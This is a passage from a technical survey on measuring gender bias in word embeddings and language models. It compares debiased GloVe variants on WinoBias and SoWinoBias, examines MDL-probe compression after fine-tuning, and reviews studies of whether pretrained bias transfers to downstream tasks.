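In each sentence, one person likes or dislikes another, and "they" always refers to the person who is liked or disliked. The test combines 16 female-typed occupations, 16 male-typed ones and 32 adjectives that writers apply more often to women than to men. Half the adjectives are positive, such as "charming" and "chaste", and half are negative, such as "nagging" and "hysterical". There are 4,096 pro-stereotypical and 4,096 anti-stereotypical sentences.

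In a coreference system like that of Lee and colleagues, the LSTM makes the vector for "they" depend partly on "beautiful". If "beautiful" is closer to "nurse" than to "doctor" in the embedding, the system may give the nurse a higher score in both sentences.

Dawkins allowed only the two occupations as answers and measured accuracy, so guessing would score 50%. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the system scored 64.2% on the pro-stereotypical sentences and 46.8% on the anti-stereotypical ones, a gap of 17.4 points. Overall, it was not much better than guessing. Since every wrong answer is the other occupation, these scores imply that the system chose the female-typed occupation in 58.7% of all the sentences.

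That preference may not come from the adjectives. The test has no sentences with neutral or male-typed adjectives, so a system that tended to link "they" to nurses and nannies would show the same kind of gap as one that associates nurses with beauty. Running the sentences with adjectives such as "tall" or "tired" would distinguish between these two explanations. All the sentences also follow one pattern, and *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) found that small changes to the pattern of a similar test can reverse which of two systems looks more biased.

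### Four debiased versions of GloVe

Dawkins compared ordinary GloVe vectors, trained on Wikipedia, with four debiased versions:

- Hard-GloVe is the result of applying hard debiasing to GloVe.
- GN-GloVe comes from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, which changed how GloVe learns its vectors. Training pushes gender information into the last number of each vector and keeps the rest of every neutral word at right angles to the gender direction. Dawkins then dropped the last number.
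- RAN-GloVe, by Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, moves each neutral word away from neighbours with which it shares a high indirect bias. Two further terms keep the word near its original position and reduce its gender part.
- INLP-GloVe uses the iterative nullspace projection of Ravfogel and colleagues. They train a linear classifier to recognise a word's gender leaning, remove the directions that the classifier relies on, and repeat this until a new linear classifier can do no better than guess.

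The last two methods address the remaining links. In ordinary GloVe, "housekeeper" is the 29th nearest neighbour of "nurse". Hard debiasing moved it to 54th, and Kumar and colleagues' method moved it to 152nd. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that gender is spread over many directions. After they removed ten directions taken from word pairs such as "she" and "he", a linear classifier still predicted a word's gender leaning correctly 80.7% of the time. Removing ten directions found by their own procedure reduced this to 54.4%.

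Dawkins put all five embeddings into a newer coreference system, published by Lee and colleagues in 2018, that combines static vectors with contextual ones from the language model ELMo. Dawkins debiased the static vectors and left ELMo unaltered. For each embedding, Dawkins trained the system both on OntoNotes alone and on OntoNotes plus a gender-swapped copy.

### Progress on WinoBias without progress on SoWinoBias

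The table gives the gaps in points. Dawkins reported absolute values, but the minus signs here mark two cases where the system did better on the anti-stereotypical sentences.

| Embedding | WinoBias gap | With swapped copy | SoWinoBias gap | With swapped copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 29.0 | 8.0 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Hard-GloVe | 7.4 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 2.3 | −7.0 | 18.3 | 2.4 |
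| RAN-GloVe | 19.6 | −3.7 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| INLP-GloVe | 10.0 | 7.1 | 22.4 | 8.3 |

With the original training text, all four debiased embeddings reduced the WinoBias gap, three of them by at least 19 points. On SoWinoBias, only RAN-GloVe reduced the gap by more than about three points, and two of the others had larger gaps than ordinary GloVe. General accuracy hardly changed, with F1 on OntoNotes between 71.1 and 72.4 in all ten cases.

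Hard-GloVe with the swapped copy has the smallest WinoBias gap of the ten systems and the largest SoWinoBias gap. A developer who tested only on WinoBias would have chosen it as the least biased. Across all ten systems, Spearman's rho between the two gaps in the table is about 0.25, which is far from significant with so few points. So even a bias measure taken on the finished coreference system can be a poor predictor of another gender bias in the same system, and we should not expect a score computed from the embedding alone to predict it better.

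The two treatments in Hard-GloVe with the swapped copy did not remove the SoWinoBias gap, which makes sense because both act on the link between "nurse" and "she", not the one between "nurse" and "beautiful". If the training text describes a nurse as beautiful, the swapped copy will too.

This doesn't explain why Hard-GloVe's gap rose from 14.3 to 27.0, or why the swapped copy reduced the gap so much for GloVe, GN-GloVe and INLP-GloVe. Perhaps a system that gains nothing from matching pronouns with occupations learns to give less weight to all gender associations, but then Hard-GloVe's gap should have shrunk too. Instead, its accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.1% on the pro-stereotypical sentences and stayed at about 50% on the anti-stereotypical ones. Dawkins doesn't explain this result.

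### What the intrinsic scores measured

Dawkins also computed several intrinsic scores for the same five embeddings. Two of these scores average WEAT's word association over the 32 adjectives, and positive values mean a female leaning. One compares the adjectives with gender words, and the other compares them with female-typed and male-typed occupations. Following Gonen and Goldberg, Dawkins also measured how often a linear classifier could recover a word's original gender leaning from its debiased vector.

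| Embedding | Adjectives and gender words | Adjectives and occupations | Leaning recovered | SoWinoBias gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.069 | 0.064 | 100% | 17.4 |
| Hard-GloVe | 0.000 | 0.047 | 92.5% | 14.3 |
| GN-GloVe | −0.002 | 0.066 | 99.1% | 18.3 |
| RAN-GloVe | 0.015 | 0.040 | 95.3% | 10.2 |
| INLP-GloVe | 0.005 | 0.017 | 52.9% | 22.4 |

Hard debiasing by construction brings the adjectives' association with gender words to zero, but the SoWinoBias gap is still 14.3 points. The score measures that association correctly, but the test sentences contain neither "she" nor "he". The adjectives' association with occupations can still mislead the system, and hard debiasing reduced that association by only about a quarter.

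The score for adjectives and occupations fits the sentences much better. With INLP-GloVe left out, it ranks the other four embeddings in exactly the order of their gaps, from RAN-GloVe to GN-GloVe. Four items would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24, so this mildly supports Katô and Miyao's view that an intrinsic measure has to use the words that matter in the task. But INLP-GloVe has by far the weakest association and the largest gap, and including it brings Spearman's rho down to zero.

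The linear classifier's results are misleading for INLP-GloVe in the same way. Its accuracy of 52.9% is close to guessing, so by this measure INLP removed nearly all the gender information. Ravfogel and colleagues also repeated the three WEAT tests for gender with first names and found no significant association left in any.

One likely reason is that INLP protects only against linear classifiers, as Ravfogel and colleagues say. They found that a small neural network could still recover the gender leaning of 85.0% of words, and Dawkins got 74.8% with a different type of non-linear classifier. Coreference systems also score links with non-linear neural networks, so they may be able to use gender information that a linear classifier misses. For this reason, the later method in *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses neural classifiers to find what to remove. Non-linear information can explain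 why bias survives INLP, but not why the gap would be larger than with ordinary GloVe, which also contains that information.

RAN-GloVe's result gives some support to measuring a word's neighbours. Kumar and colleagues proposed a score called the gender-based illicit proximity estimate. For each word, it takes the share of the 100 nearest neighbours whose indirect bias with that word exceeds a threshold. It then averages these shares over many words, giving more weight to words that affect others' neighbourhoods. On the words in SoWinoBias, RAN-GloVe had the lowest score of the five embeddings, 0.083, followed by Hard-GloVe with 0.102. These two also have the smallest gaps without the swapped copy, so Dawkins does not rule out that lowering the score further would reduce the bias. But INLP-GloVe has the third-lowest score and the largest gap, and five embeddings are too few to establish a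 correlation.

### The same vectors in two coreference systems

Earlier studies had tested four of these embeddings on WinoBias in Lee and colleagues' 2017 system, which has no contextual embeddings. The first three gaps come from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, and the fourth comes from Kumar and colleagues.

| Embedding | WinoBias gap, 2017 system | WinoBias gap, 2018 system |
|---|---|---|
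| GloVe | 30.2 | 29.0 |
| Hard-GloVe | 15.7 | 7.4 |
| GN-GloVe | 16.1 | 2.3 |
| RAN-GloVe | −0.4 | 19.6 |

In the older system, RAN-GloVe practically eliminated the gap, and GN-GloVe was the worst of the three debiased embeddings. In the newer system, their order was reversed. An intrinsic score computed from the static vectors is the same for both systems, so it could not have predicted both results, however well its word lists matched the test.

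ELMo is the obvious explanation, since it was trained on text with the usual gender associations and nobody debiased it. When the static vectors no longer help the system match "she" with "nurse", the system can learn during training on OntoNotes to rely on ELMo's vectors instead. This would explain why RAN-GloVe did so much worse in the newer system.

It does not explain the other two debiased embeddings, whose gaps shrank by 8 and 14 points even though the newer system had an additional source of bias. Hard-GloVe with the swapped copy had a gap of 2.1 points, from which Dawkins even concludes that this kind of bias can be removed without debiasing the contextual embeddings. How the systems learn to use each input seems to depend on which other inputs are available, in a way that nobody could have predicted from the static vectors.

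### One figure for each system

Dawkins and the two studies of the older system give one figure for each combination of embedding and training text, with no range over repeated training runs. Every gap in these tables appears to come from a single run. Training starts from random weights and takes the documents in random order, so a second run with the same embedding would give a somewhat different gap.

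Coreference systems with similar accuracy can differ widely in gender bias by chance alone. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a contextual language model, 25 times from different random starting points, then trained five coreference models on each version. Accuracy on a test similar to WinoBias was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points. But the bias score, which was the correlation between the systems' errors and the gender balance of occupations, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

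Most of that variation came from training BERT itself. Dawkins used the same ELMo throughout, and each embedding was fixed, so repeated runs would probably vary less. The choice of test sentences also adds some uncertainty. Dawkins's WinoBias test has 396 sentences in each version. Treating them as independent gives each gap a standard error of roughly 3.4 points, before any variation between training runs, so chance could easily produce the difference between 2.1 and 7.1 points in the WinoBias results. SoWinoBias has ten times as many sentences, but they recombine the same 64 words, so its gaps are less precise than they would be with that many independent sentences.

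The SoWinoBias gap of 14.3 points for Hard-GloVe is therefore good evidence that a system can be clearly biased even when its embeddings score zero on direct bias, but the 3.1-point improvement over ordinary GloVe may be chance. INLP left a large gap, but a single run is weak evidence that it made the gap five points worse. The rise to 27.0 for Hard-GloVe with the swapped copy and the 20-point difference for RAN-GloVe between the two systems are less likely to be chance. Still, a few more training runs of each would be enough to check, and the RAN-GloVe comparison also combines results from two research groups.

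## Measuring how much gender a fine-tuned model encodes

Most of the experiments so far changed the word embeddings and then looked for an effect on coreference. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) instead debiased the training text for the task and measured how this changed the representations inside the model. They also trained each system ten times with different random seeds, which shows how much the results vary by chance.

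Orgad and colleagues' coreference system has the same basic design as the one Dawkins used, but its vectors come from RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT that had already been trained on a large amount of general text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, which means they trained it further on OntoNotes, at the same time as the layers that score the links. RoBERTa's vectors change during this training, unlike the frozen GloVe vectors of the 2017 system, so an intrinsic measure taken afterwards could reflect the effect of the training text.

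### Counting bits instead of correct answers

The intrinsic measure comes from a probe trained on the model's representations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, showed that a probe's accuracy can mislead. They trained one probe to recognise parts of speech from the lowest layer of the language model ELMo, and another to reproduce labels that a program had assigned to words at random. The probe for the random labels was more accurate, at 96.3% against 93.7%. A large enough probe can memorise which label belongs to which word.

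Voita and Titov therefore measure how much effort it takes to learn the labels. They imagine a sender who knows all the labels and a receiver who has only the representations. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any prediction. Both then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block in fewer bits. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue in this way to the end. A label to which the probe gave the probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so good predictions make the message short:

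code length by guessing = n × log₂ K, for n labels with K possible values

code length with the probe = cost of the first block by guessing + sum of −log₂ p over all later labels

compression = code length by guessing ÷ code length with the probe

With two possible labels, guessing costs one bit per label, so 1,000 labels cost 1,000 bits. If the probe reduces this to 500 bits, compression is 2. Here is an invented case that comes out close to that:

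| Labels | Probability given to the correct label | Bits per label | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0.50 (guessing) | 1.00 | 100 |
| Next 300 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 148 |
| Last 600 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 249 |

The message takes 497 bits, so compression is 1,000 ÷ 497, or about 2.0. A probe that needed 400 labels before it could predict anything would have had a longer code, even if its final accuracy were the same. In the ELMo experiment, the random labels took 302,000 bits and the parts of speech took 173,000, so code length distinguished the real pattern from the random labels, which accuracy had not done.

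Compression can also fall below 1, because confident mistakes lengthen the code. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of only 0.25, encoding that label takes two bits, twice as many as with a guess.

### What the probe reads in a WinoBias sentence

For coreference, Orgad and colleagues masked the pronouns in WinoBias sentences and took the vectors that the fine-tuned RoBERTa computes for the occupations. The probe has to predict from its vector whether each occupation is stereotypically male or female. Without the masking, the vector for "physician" could contain traces of a "he" or "she" later in the sentence.

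They also sorted the data so that new occupations enter the probe's training set gradually. Otherwise, with only 40 occupations, the probe could succeed by memorising each one's label. With the sorted data, it has to classify "secretary" before training on that word, using what it learned from occupations such as "nurse" and "carpenter". Earlier classifiers had similarly recovered the gender leaning of unseen words from static embeddings. High compression means that the model represents female-typed and male-typed occupations differently, in a consistent way that extends to new occupations.

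Orgad and colleagues compared this with CEAT, which computes the WEAT effect size many times, each time using word vectors from different sentences, and takes a weighted average. They took the sentences from Reddit comments and used the career words, family words and original first names from WEAT 6. This test was the only one of ten that detected a clear bias in RoBERTa before fine-tuning.

### Compression and the WinoBias gap

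The table gives averages over ten runs. The gap is in F1 points and combines both sentence types and both halves of WinoBias.

| Training text | Compression | CEAT | WinoBias gap | F1 on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 0.35 | 6.63 | 76.4 |
| Names anonymised | 2.07 | 0.31 | 7.26 | 76.5 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 1.50 | 0.27 | 2.30 | 77.2 |
| Both changes | 1.54 | 0.25 | 2.42 | 77.2 |

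Counterfactual augmentation, which adds a gender-swapped copy of the training text, reduced the gap by about two thirds and also lowered compression. Chance cannot explain the reduction of more than four points, because the gap's standard deviation across runs was 1.0 point on the original text and 0.5 points with augmentation. Anonymising names raised compression slightly. It also increased the gap, but not by a statistically significant amount.

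Across all runs, compression had an R squared of 0.821 with the WinoBias gap (a correlation of about 0.91), while CEAT had an R squared of 0.246. The CEAT effect sizes were also below 0.5, the usual threshold for a medium effect, so someone relying on CEAT might have concluded that even the system trained on the original text had little bias.

Fine-tuning moved the two measures in opposite directions. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa had a compression of 0.96, so the probe did slightly worse than guessing. Training on the original OntoNotes raised compression to 1.98 but lowered CEAT from 0.49 to 0.35. Compression may have risen because matching pronouns with stereotypical occupations helps the system find links in OntoNotes, so it learns to separate stereotypically male and female occupations more clearly. Separating career words from family words doesn't help it in this way.

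RoBERTa may still have had occupational stereotypes before fine-tuning, despite the 0.96. If the occupations are about equally frequent in the data, the first block (the first 2%) covers only one of them, and the probe has to generalise from very few words for some time after that. More generally, Hai and Li (2026) proved in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* that, below a threshold that depends on the amount of data and the strength of the signal, no test can reliably distinguish a linear probe's output from chance. A weak result may then mean only that the probe had too little to work with.

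Orgad and colleagues also calculated six other bias measures that add up differences over all occupations, such as differences in recall. Compression predicted these about equally well, with R squared between 0.78 and 0.84. These results add less support than six independent measures would, because all the measures are calculated from the same answers to the same sentences.

Compression did not predict three further measures, which correlate each occupation's gap with its percentage of women (R squared was between 0.02 and 0.22). Orgad and colleagues suspect the labour statistics, which may not match how often the training text mentions women in each occupation. Another, simpler reason is that a correlation stays the same if every gap shrinks by the same factor. Augmentation reduced the sum of the recall gaps from 4.88 to 2.04, but their correlation with the percentage of women only fell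 from 0.65 to 0.61, so there was little change for compression to predict.

### Retraining the final layer

A fine-tuned system may be less biased because RoBERTa's vectors contain less information about gender, or because the layers on top have learned not to use it. To distinguish these explanations, Orgad and colleagues froze the fine-tuned RoBERTa, discarded the classification layer above it and trained a new one on the original, unbalanced text. If the vectors have lost the information, the new layer should not be able to restore the bias.

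| Training text for RoBERTa | Compression | Gap before retraining | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
| Names anonymised | 2.07 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 |
| Both changes | 1.54 | 2.42 | 2.86 |

Less than half of the removed bias returned. Augmentation had made the gap 4.3 points smaller than the ordinary system's, and 2.4 points of that reduction remained. With anonymised names as well, 3.2 of 4.2 points remained. All the new layers were trained on the same original text, so the remaining differences between the systems must come from the representations beneath them. Much of the debiasing had therefore taken place in the representations, which is the best evidence in the study that they matter for coreference bias.

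After retraining, compression still had an R squared of 0.709 with the gap, while CEAT's dropped to 0.005. But compression ranked the two augmented systems in the wrong order, since the one without anonymised names had slightly lower compression but ended up with the larger gap.

Orgad and colleagues also conclude that anonymising names increased the bias inside the model, and that retraining revealed the increase. The numbers support this only weakly. The gap of the anonymised systems rose only from 7.26 to 7.42, and the difference became significant mainly because the gap of the ordinary systems happened to fall. There were also five retrained layers for each of the ten models, which makes a small difference easier to detect.

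### Superficial debiasing in occupation prediction

The retraining test gave a more dramatic result on another task, predicting a person's occupation from a short biography. The dataset, Bias in Bios, contains almost 400,000 web biographies covering 28 occupations. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with a single linear layer on top, and the probe predicted the gender of the person described.

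They tried three ways of debiasing the training text. Scrubbing removes first names and words such as "she" and "husband". Subsampling leaves out biographies, and oversampling repeats them, until each occupation has as many women as men. The bias measure in the table is the correlation, across occupations, between the percentage of women and the difference in recall between women and men. It is zero if the system's errors do not follow the gender balance of the occupations.

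| Training text | Compression | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling reduced the bias by more than half without significantly changing compression, and training a new final layer brought most of the bias back. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. The system's predictions are less biased, but its representations still contain the information a new layer needs to make biased predictions. They also froze RoBERTa and trained only a linear layer on its vectors. Subsampling still lowered the bias from 0.84 to 0.16, which confirmed that changes to the final layer alone can reduce it.

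Debiased language models can pose a similar problem even before fine-tuning. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) tested one method that removes a gender direction from the vectors of the language model ALBERT. Their classifier still predicted which gender people associate with a word almost as accurately as before, but with less confidence. A classifier for a new task could use the same remaining gender information.

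The correlations were much weaker in occupation prediction than in coreference. The R squared between compression and the bias measure in the table was 0.046 before retraining and 0.304 after. It also rose for most of the other bias measures, reaching at most 0.567, but fell from 0.353 to 0.046 for the sum of the differences in false positive rates. Most values also rose with DeBERTa, another language model, but none exceeded 0.25. CEAT predicted almost nothing in either case.

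The rise after retraining suggests that compression better predicts how a model's representations will behave under a new layer trained on ordinary text than how the finished system behaves now. This makes it useful to someone who wants to adapt a debiased model to another task, but it can be misleading about the finished system. In Orgad and colleagues' table, the scrubbed system had less than half the compression of the subsampled one and more than twice the bias, which contradicts their statement that lower compression gives confidence that one model is less biased than another.

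### Two groups of coreference runs

The correlation of 0.91 in coreference is as high as the best ones that Katô and Miyao later found for WEAT, but their 45 embeddings covered many levels of bias, while the 40 coreference runs of Orgad and colleagues fall into roughly two groups. Without augmentation, compression averages about 2.0 and the gap about 6.9 points; with augmentation, they average about 1.5 and 2.4. The distance between the two groups can produce a high R squared by itself.

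We can calculate how much the grouping contributes from the published averages and standard deviations. If compression and the gap were uncorrelated among runs with the same training text, R squared over all 40 runs would still be about 0.79. The actual value of 0.821 is barely higher, and a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 among runs with the same text would produce it. The same calculation for the retrained systems gives about 0.68, compared with the reported 0.709.

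The experiment shows that a treatment that greatly reduces the gap also reduces compression. It doesn't show that a developer could use compression to choose between two systems trained on augmented text, or to notice that a new version is one point worse than the last. Adding gender-swapped copies of a tenth of the documents, then a fifth, and so on, would have produced the intermediate levels needed to test this. None of the four kinds of training text reduced average compression to 1, so the results also don't show whether the gap would disappear at that level.

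### The same sentences in the probe and the test

Compression also had the advantage over CEAT of being measured on the same WinoBias sentences and the same 40 occupations as the coreference test, while CEAT compared career and family words in Reddit comments. Orgad and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the difference in results. That explanation became more plausible when Katô and Miyao matched WEAT's word lists to the task and found that WEAT, too, predicted the WinoBias gap well. Running CEAT on the WinoBias occupations, or the probe on occupations in unrelated text, would have separated the effect of the words from the effect of the measure.

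Correlations can still be weak when the probe is run on the same data used to test the system, as Orgad and colleagues found with biographies in occupation prediction. WinoBias may be an easier case because the probe and the coreference system use an occupation's stereotypical gender in nearly the same way. In a biography, the person's gender is one piece of information among many, and the final layer can learn not to use it.

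### When more gender information does not mean more bias

Studies of other tasks have found no relation between compression and bias, or even a reversed one. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) probed models that search for documents. They removed gender from the models' vectors with iterative nullspace projection, which lowered compression to 1.4. Searches about women and men worsened by equal amounts, so the gap between them stayed the same. They infer that the gap came from the queries or the documents. They also report in a footnote that they repeated the experiments of Orgad and colleagues with this removal method and got equivalent results, so the method probably does not explain why the two studies' findings differ.

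The reversal occurred with biases that do not concern social groups. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied systems that predict whether one sentence follows from another. These systems often predict that it does if the other sentence contains all its words. One debiasing method raised accuracy from 38.9% to 74.0% on sentences where this shortcut fails, but compression of the shortcut also rose, from 3.2 to 4.9. A system may need to detect a misleading cue in order to discount it. The debiasing methods also differ. Mendelson and Belinkov changed how the system learns from each example, whereas Orgad and colleagues changed the training text. Whatever the reason for the reversal, a developer can't assume that lower compression goes with less bias until someone has checked this for the task and debiasing method.

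### How much work the probe saves

Compression takes much more work to measure than WEAT because the model has to be probed after fine-tuning. An earlier measurement would not be enough, since fine-tuning can move compression in either direction. It raised compression from 0.96 to 1.98 in coreference and lowered it from 10.12 to 4.12 in occupation prediction. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, found a similar decrease when they fine-tuned two versions of BERT and one of RoBERTa on the biographies. (Their printed formula for compression is upside down, but their figures follow the usual definition.) They suggest that much of the bias in such systems may originate in the final layer, which a probe of the representations below it would miss.

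Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned one coreference system in three hours on a single graphics processor. Anyone who has a fine-tuned system and the WinoBias sentences for the probe can run the system on those sentences and measure the gap directly. The probe also needs access to a model's internal layers. The survey *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (2023) gives this as a reason researchers had been using intrinsic measures less, since many newer models are not open to inspection.

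Orgad and colleagues recommend compression especially where there is little or no data for testing the task. A probe also needs labels, but a list of stereotypical occupations or a set of biographies may be available when a test like WinoBias is not. However, the strong correlation comes from the one task that has such a test, and the probe used sentences from that test. For that task, compression is more useful as an addition to the WinoBias gap than as a replacement for it. A small gap with high compression is a reason to retrain the final layer and see whether the bias comes back.

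## Pretrained language models before and after fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues applied their intrinsic measure after fine-tuning, but a developer would rather know beforehand whether a pretrained model's bias will survive it. Some researchers have tested cause and effect by changing a model's bias, training the model for a task and checking whether its bias on the task changed too. Others have compared many existing models to see whether those with high intrinsic scores are also more biased on a task, which tests whether the scores help in choosing a model. Most of these studies date from 2019 to 2024 and use models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are small by today's standards. Only two of the main studies included coreference.

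### ELMo in a coreference system

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues followed up their WinoBias experiments with a study of ELMo. The text used to train ELMo contains 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones. Because of this imbalance, even the female-typed occupations from WinoBias occur more often with male pronouns (81,000 times) than with female ones (36,000). But these occupations occur with a larger share of the female pronouns (2.3%) than of the male ones (1.5%), which is consistent with the stereotype.

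"Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings" compared ELMo's vectors for the same occupation in a sentence and in a gender-swapped copy. The vectors differed along two main directions, where GloVe has one. The first separates male from female contexts, and the second separates male-typed from female-typed occupations. A classifier also predicted the gender of the person in the sentence from the occupation's vector, and it was correct for 95.1% of the men and 80.6% of the women. With 62 test sentences for each gender, that is a difference of nine sentences.

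They then tested Lee and colleagues' 2018 coreference system, which uses both GloVe and ELMo. The first row shows the older system for comparison, and the minus sign means a better result on the anti-stereotypical sentences.

| System | Type 1 gap | Type 2 gap | F1 on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe only (2017 system) | 26.6 | 13.5 | 67.7 |
| GloVe and ELMo (2018 system) | 29.6 | 7.1 | 72.7 |
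| The same, with gender-swapped training copy | 1.0 | −1.2 | 71.0 |
| The same, with neutralised GloVe | 14.3 | 1.6 | 71.0 |
| The same, with neutralised GloVe and ELMo | 11.1 | 1.1 | 71.1 |

The Type 1 gap is nearly 30 points with ELMo, only three more than with GloVe, and the Type 2 gap is smaller with ELMo. The paper's introduction incorrectly describes the Type 1 gap as nearly 30% higher with ELMo than with GloVe. The two systems also differ in design, so this comparison can't isolate ELMo's effect.

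In the neutralising experiment, Zhao and colleagues ran ELMo on each test sentence and on a gender-swapped copy, then gave the coreference system the average of the two vectors for each word. The "he" and "she" versions of a WinoBias sentence are each other's swapped copies, so they receive the same averages, and ELMo can't cause the 11.1-point difference that remains between them. That difference must come from the system's other inputs, such as the static vectors, which still distinguish the two pronouns.

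With the gender-swapped copy, the Type 1 gap fell to one point, although ELMo itself had not changed. Dawkins later measured a gap of 8.0 points in the same kind of system with ordinary GloVe vectors and a swapped copy, so debiased GloVe vectors may also have contributed to the earlier one-point gap.

### Debiasing RoBERTa before training it for coreference

ELMo's weights stayed fixed in that experiment, but fine-tuning changes the pretrained model and could undo earlier debiasing. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) tested this with RoBERTa on several tasks, including coreference.

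For coreference, they began by fine-tuning RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. At the same time, they trained a second classifier, called an adversary, to predict each person's gender from RoBERTa's vectors. RoBERTa's training rewarded it for correct occupations and for making the adversary fail:

cost for RoBERTa = error in predicting occupation − error of the adversary

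(The printed formula adds the adversary's error, which would train RoBERTa to help the adversary, but the text describes the method correctly.) They then discarded both classifiers, kept RoBERTa and fine-tuned it on OntoNotes for coreference without further debiasing. This procedure is meant to let developers use a model that somebody else has already debiased for other tasks, without repeating the debiasing.

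| Training before OntoNotes | WinoBias gap | Standard deviation | F1 on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.04 | 0.5 | 76.5 |
| Biographies | 10.54 | 0.7 | 76.7 |
| Biographies with adversary | 9.27 | 1.4 | 76.3 |

Training on biographies made the coreference system more biased, perhaps because the pronouns in them help predict occupations. Debiasing during that stage removed about half of the increase, lowering bias from 10.54 to 9.27, but the system was still more biased than one using RoBERTa directly. With three runs of each system and this much variation, the 1.3-point improvement could easily be chance.

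Jin and colleagues also tried to reduce three kinds of bias at once by first training RoBERTa on biographies and two collections of social media posts. Without debiasing, the resulting coreference system had a gap of 9.91 points. One combination of debiasing methods lowered this to 8.67. Another lowered it to 4.93 in a single run, the only result clearly better than ordinary RoBERTa. The other five runs with that combination produced hardly usable systems, with F1 below 46.

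The results for hate speech detection were better. The detectors wrongly flagged harmless sentences more often for some groups than for others, and Jin and colleagues added up these differences on a set of template sentences. For one dataset, training first on another hate speech dataset with debiasing lowered the total from 20.0 to 12.2. But the same extra training without debiasing lowered it to 14.0, so about three quarters of the improvement did not come from debiasing. The abstract's general conclusion that debiasing carries over to new tasks has only weak support for coreference.

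### The bias transfer hypothesis

The idea behind such debiasing is that the stereotypes a language model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on a task after fine-tuning. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named this the bias transfer hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They tested it on two classification tasks, predicting occupations from biographies and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, but not on coreference resolution.

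For occupations, they adapted an intrinsic measure that Kurita and colleagues had introduced in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019). It uses template sentences such as "she is a nurse" and compares the probability a model gives them with the probability it gives when the occupation is masked:

pronoun bias = log(p(she) ÷ prior(she)) − log(p(he) ÷ prior(he))

Dividing by the prior corrects for a model's general preference for one pronoun. For example, if naming the occupation raises the probability of "she" from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of "he" from 0.6 to 0.3, the pronoun bias is log 3 − log 0.5, or about 1.8. The task measure was recall for women's biographies divided by recall for men's, computed for each of 28 occupations. Steed and colleagues removed the pronouns from the biographies, so the classifier had to rely on other clues to gender.

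They debiased RoBERTa by subtracting the part of its word vectors that lies along gender directions, and also tried subtracting many times that amount. The pronoun bias fell, but the task results barely changed. Biographies of surgeons that used "he" were still 1.3 times as likely to be classified correctly as those that used "she". They also trained a model from random weights, without pretraining. Across occupations, its ratios of recall for "he" and "she" biographies correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained model. Bias in the biographies was therefore enough to produce nearly the same pattern of errors in a model that had learned no stereotypes beforehand.

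There was nevertheless a correlation of 0.43 between RoBERTa's pronoun bias for an occupation and the recall ratio for that occupation. Steed and colleagues explained it with a regression, in simplified form:

log recall ratio = a + b × pronoun bias + c × share of biographies that use "she"

Nurses are mostly women in both the web text used for pretraining and the biographies, so the biographies could cause the classifier's errors and also make pretraining appear to have an effect. In a regression that separates the effects of pretraining and the biographies, a 10% increase in the share of women's biographies went with a 6.5% higher recall ratio, while a large change of 0.3 in pronoun bias went with a change of only 0.5%.

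This makes the fine-tuning data the main explanation, but balancing the number of men and women in each occupation did not solve the problem either. The recall ratios after balancing were almost perfectly correlated with the original ones (0.94). That seems to contradict Orgad and colleagues, who more than halved their bias measure by balancing the biographies. The results may differ because their biographies still contained pronouns. A classifier can learn from balanced data that "she" is unrelated to occupation, but balancing may have less effect on the subtler clues that remain once the pronouns are removed. The studies also used different measures, and the correlation could be 0.94 even if all the gaps had shrunk uniformly.

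The toxicity experiment gives the best evidence that pretrained bias can survive fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues removed every comment containing any of 50 terms for groups of people, such as "gay", from the fine-tuning data. The differences between these terms in pretrained RoBERTa still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern, and the model even classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Without pretraining, the correlation fell to 0.09, so these associations must have come from pretraining. If the fine-tuning data contain little about a word, the model can keep the associations it learned earlier.

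### Removing more than the pronouns

Two years later, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with BERT. They likewise found that altering the pretrained model had little effect and that balancing the biographies did not help. (They also reprint a formula from the earlier paper that gives the rate of missed toxic comments where the text speaks of false alarms.)

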